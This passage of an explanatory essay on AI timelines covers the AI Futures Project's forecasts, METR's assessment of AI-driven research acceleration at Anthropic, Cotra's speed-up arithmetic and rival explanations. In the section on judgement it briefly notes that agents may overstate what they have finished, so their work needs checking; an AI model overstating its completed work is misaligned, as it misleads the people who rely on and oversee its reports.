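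Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but Kokotajlo replies that this affects the growth rate only if the exaggeration is growing. If people always report twice the true gain, the doubling time comes out the same. The starting level would still be wrong. If uplift in August was really 1.2 and not 2, Kokotajlo's forecast date would be a year later. Changes in who answered the survey could also make uplift seem to grow when it hasn't, and METR warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

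A more basic problem is that even a large uplift doesn't show that agents can do the work alone. The full model assumes that agents take over harder and harder coding tasks until they can do all of them. It represents the share of tasks agents can do as a curve that would level off above 100%, because the forecasters consider it unrealistic that people would remain better at some important coding tasks forever. The model therefore excludes the case in which agents get stuck at 95 or 99% of the work.

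The group also tried two other approaches. The first extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Todd cautions in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. The second approach compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario. The group judged that progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and that at 75% of the scenario's pace the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

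Kokotajlo was struck that the uplift, revenue and time horizon methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have leaned towards its existing views without realising it. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. All the August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the forecast dates too early.

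### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI is speeding up research at an AI company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

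Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

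METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that perhaps 80% of the current speed-up is due to AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast using the 1.9 figure, or about 1.3 times as fast using the 1.4 figure.

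Outsiders can't check the evidence for the 80%. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would especially want to know. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its conclusions are more credible than the company's own, but readers have to trust its interpretation.

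AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The figure measures only how fast the company's models improve at well-specified tasks. Better ideas, data or experiments can also improve models, so the figure doesn't measure how much code Anthropic's engineers or agents produce. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". The assessment is therefore evidence of a large uplift in AI research, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could do without its programmers.

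### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must speed up researchers by much more than it speeds up AI progress. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software, meaning the methods for building and training models. If each normally supplies half of the progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

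Software improvement in turn needs both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, in which case researchers have to work 3², or 9, times as fast. The table applies the same steps to smaller speed-ups.

| Progress due to AI | Software must improve | Researchers must work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 9 times as fast |
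| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

Cotra raises the estimate for a doubling to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Cotra considers the match surprisingly good, but stresses that the calculation is very uncertain.

The choice of formula matters as much as METR's figures do. If overall progress is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55, the exponent Kwa used, researchers would have to work only 3.5 times as fast to double the rate of progress.

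Cotra's figure of 10 is a speed-up, not a headcount. Under the AI Futures Project's square-root rule, a company would need 100 times as many people to get the same speed-up, so a company with 1,000 researchers and this speed-up would match one with 100,000. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired, in which case there is no equivalent headcount.

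### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment surprised many of the people who follow AI research most closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%.

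In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by moving their dates much earlier. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Such a system could do all of a company's AI research, including the coding, so the forecast implies an automated coder by then. In August, Kokotajlo had given the same milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

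| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of capability score | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations in which AI now speeds up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |

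These methods aren't independent, because most rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. The February 2027 date deserves the least weight, since it comes from keeping only the rare simulations that matched METR's figure. Lifland and colleagues found that the date gets later when they also require AI to have sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May. They published quickly and say there may be errors in the modelling, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

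The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved as follows:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model with less speed-up from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
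| August 2026 | Automated coder | About spring 2028, from the simple uplift method | Slightly earlier | Uplift replaced time horizons as the main measure |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The latest change is larger than it appears, because the superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than the automated coder.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

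In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic, pointing out that OpenAI's models accelerated similarly in 2024, when their scores began to rise about twice as fast. Few people attributed that to coding agents, which were still weak. The usual explanation was reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't accelerate until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit later.

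Epoch AI's analysis of capability trends makes this plausible. It found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and that the scores of reasoning models had risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. The lower figure METR found for all developers also fits, since an industry that had already sped up in 2024 would show a smaller change in 2025.

A single large jump with Mythos might also explain the scores of the models Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz notes that the internal models METR plotted don't fit that explanation, because they kept improving quickly afterwards. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the graph and finds that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well. That is consistent with a real acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's main estimate.

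METR's best reply is evidence it can't publish, which persuaded its staff that AI is causing most of the current speed-up. Reasoning models may have started the acceleration, and AI may have kept it going.

### Experiments, judgement and coordination

Even if AI caused the speed-up, computing power for experiments could limit further gains. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling without faster growth in computing power rules out the strongest version of this objection, in which extra researchers hardly help. The doubling doesn't rule out a later bottleneck, which Davidson always considered more likely. Some new methods may also work only on larger models, in which case researchers would have to wait for more chips however fast they worked. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration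 over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

This objection applies less to an automated coder than to a superhuman AI researcher, because programmers at an ordinary company seldom need weeks of computing to find out whether their code works.

Judgement is a more serious obstacle to replacing programmers. Halstead supports short timelines by citing preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. But the testers could verify the answers to these tasks, and agents do best on tasks of that kind. Halstead also suggests that agents' honesty and reliability could become the limit. An agent that overstates what it has finished needs someone to check its work, however well it codes. Present uplift already reflects the effort of checking, so the uplift method allows for it as long as agents' honesty improves as fast as their technical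 skill. If it doesn't, uplift will grow more slowly than the forecast assumes.

The same reasoning applies to coordination, which FutureSearch gave as the reason for much of its 14.7-month allowance for unforeseen difficulties. Uplift at today's companies reflects the problems of running a few agents per engineer. A company without programmers would need far larger teams of agents to organise themselves, and a trend based on engineers who supervise their own agents can't show whether they could do so.

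Growth could also slow if its causes don't last. *METR Time Horizons* reported in early 2026 that horizons had begun growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and that share can't keep rising for long. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026.

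The next year of capability scores should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from reasoning models, its scores should keep rising at roughly the current rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the scores should rise even faster, unless the benchmarks become too easy to measure the acceleration.
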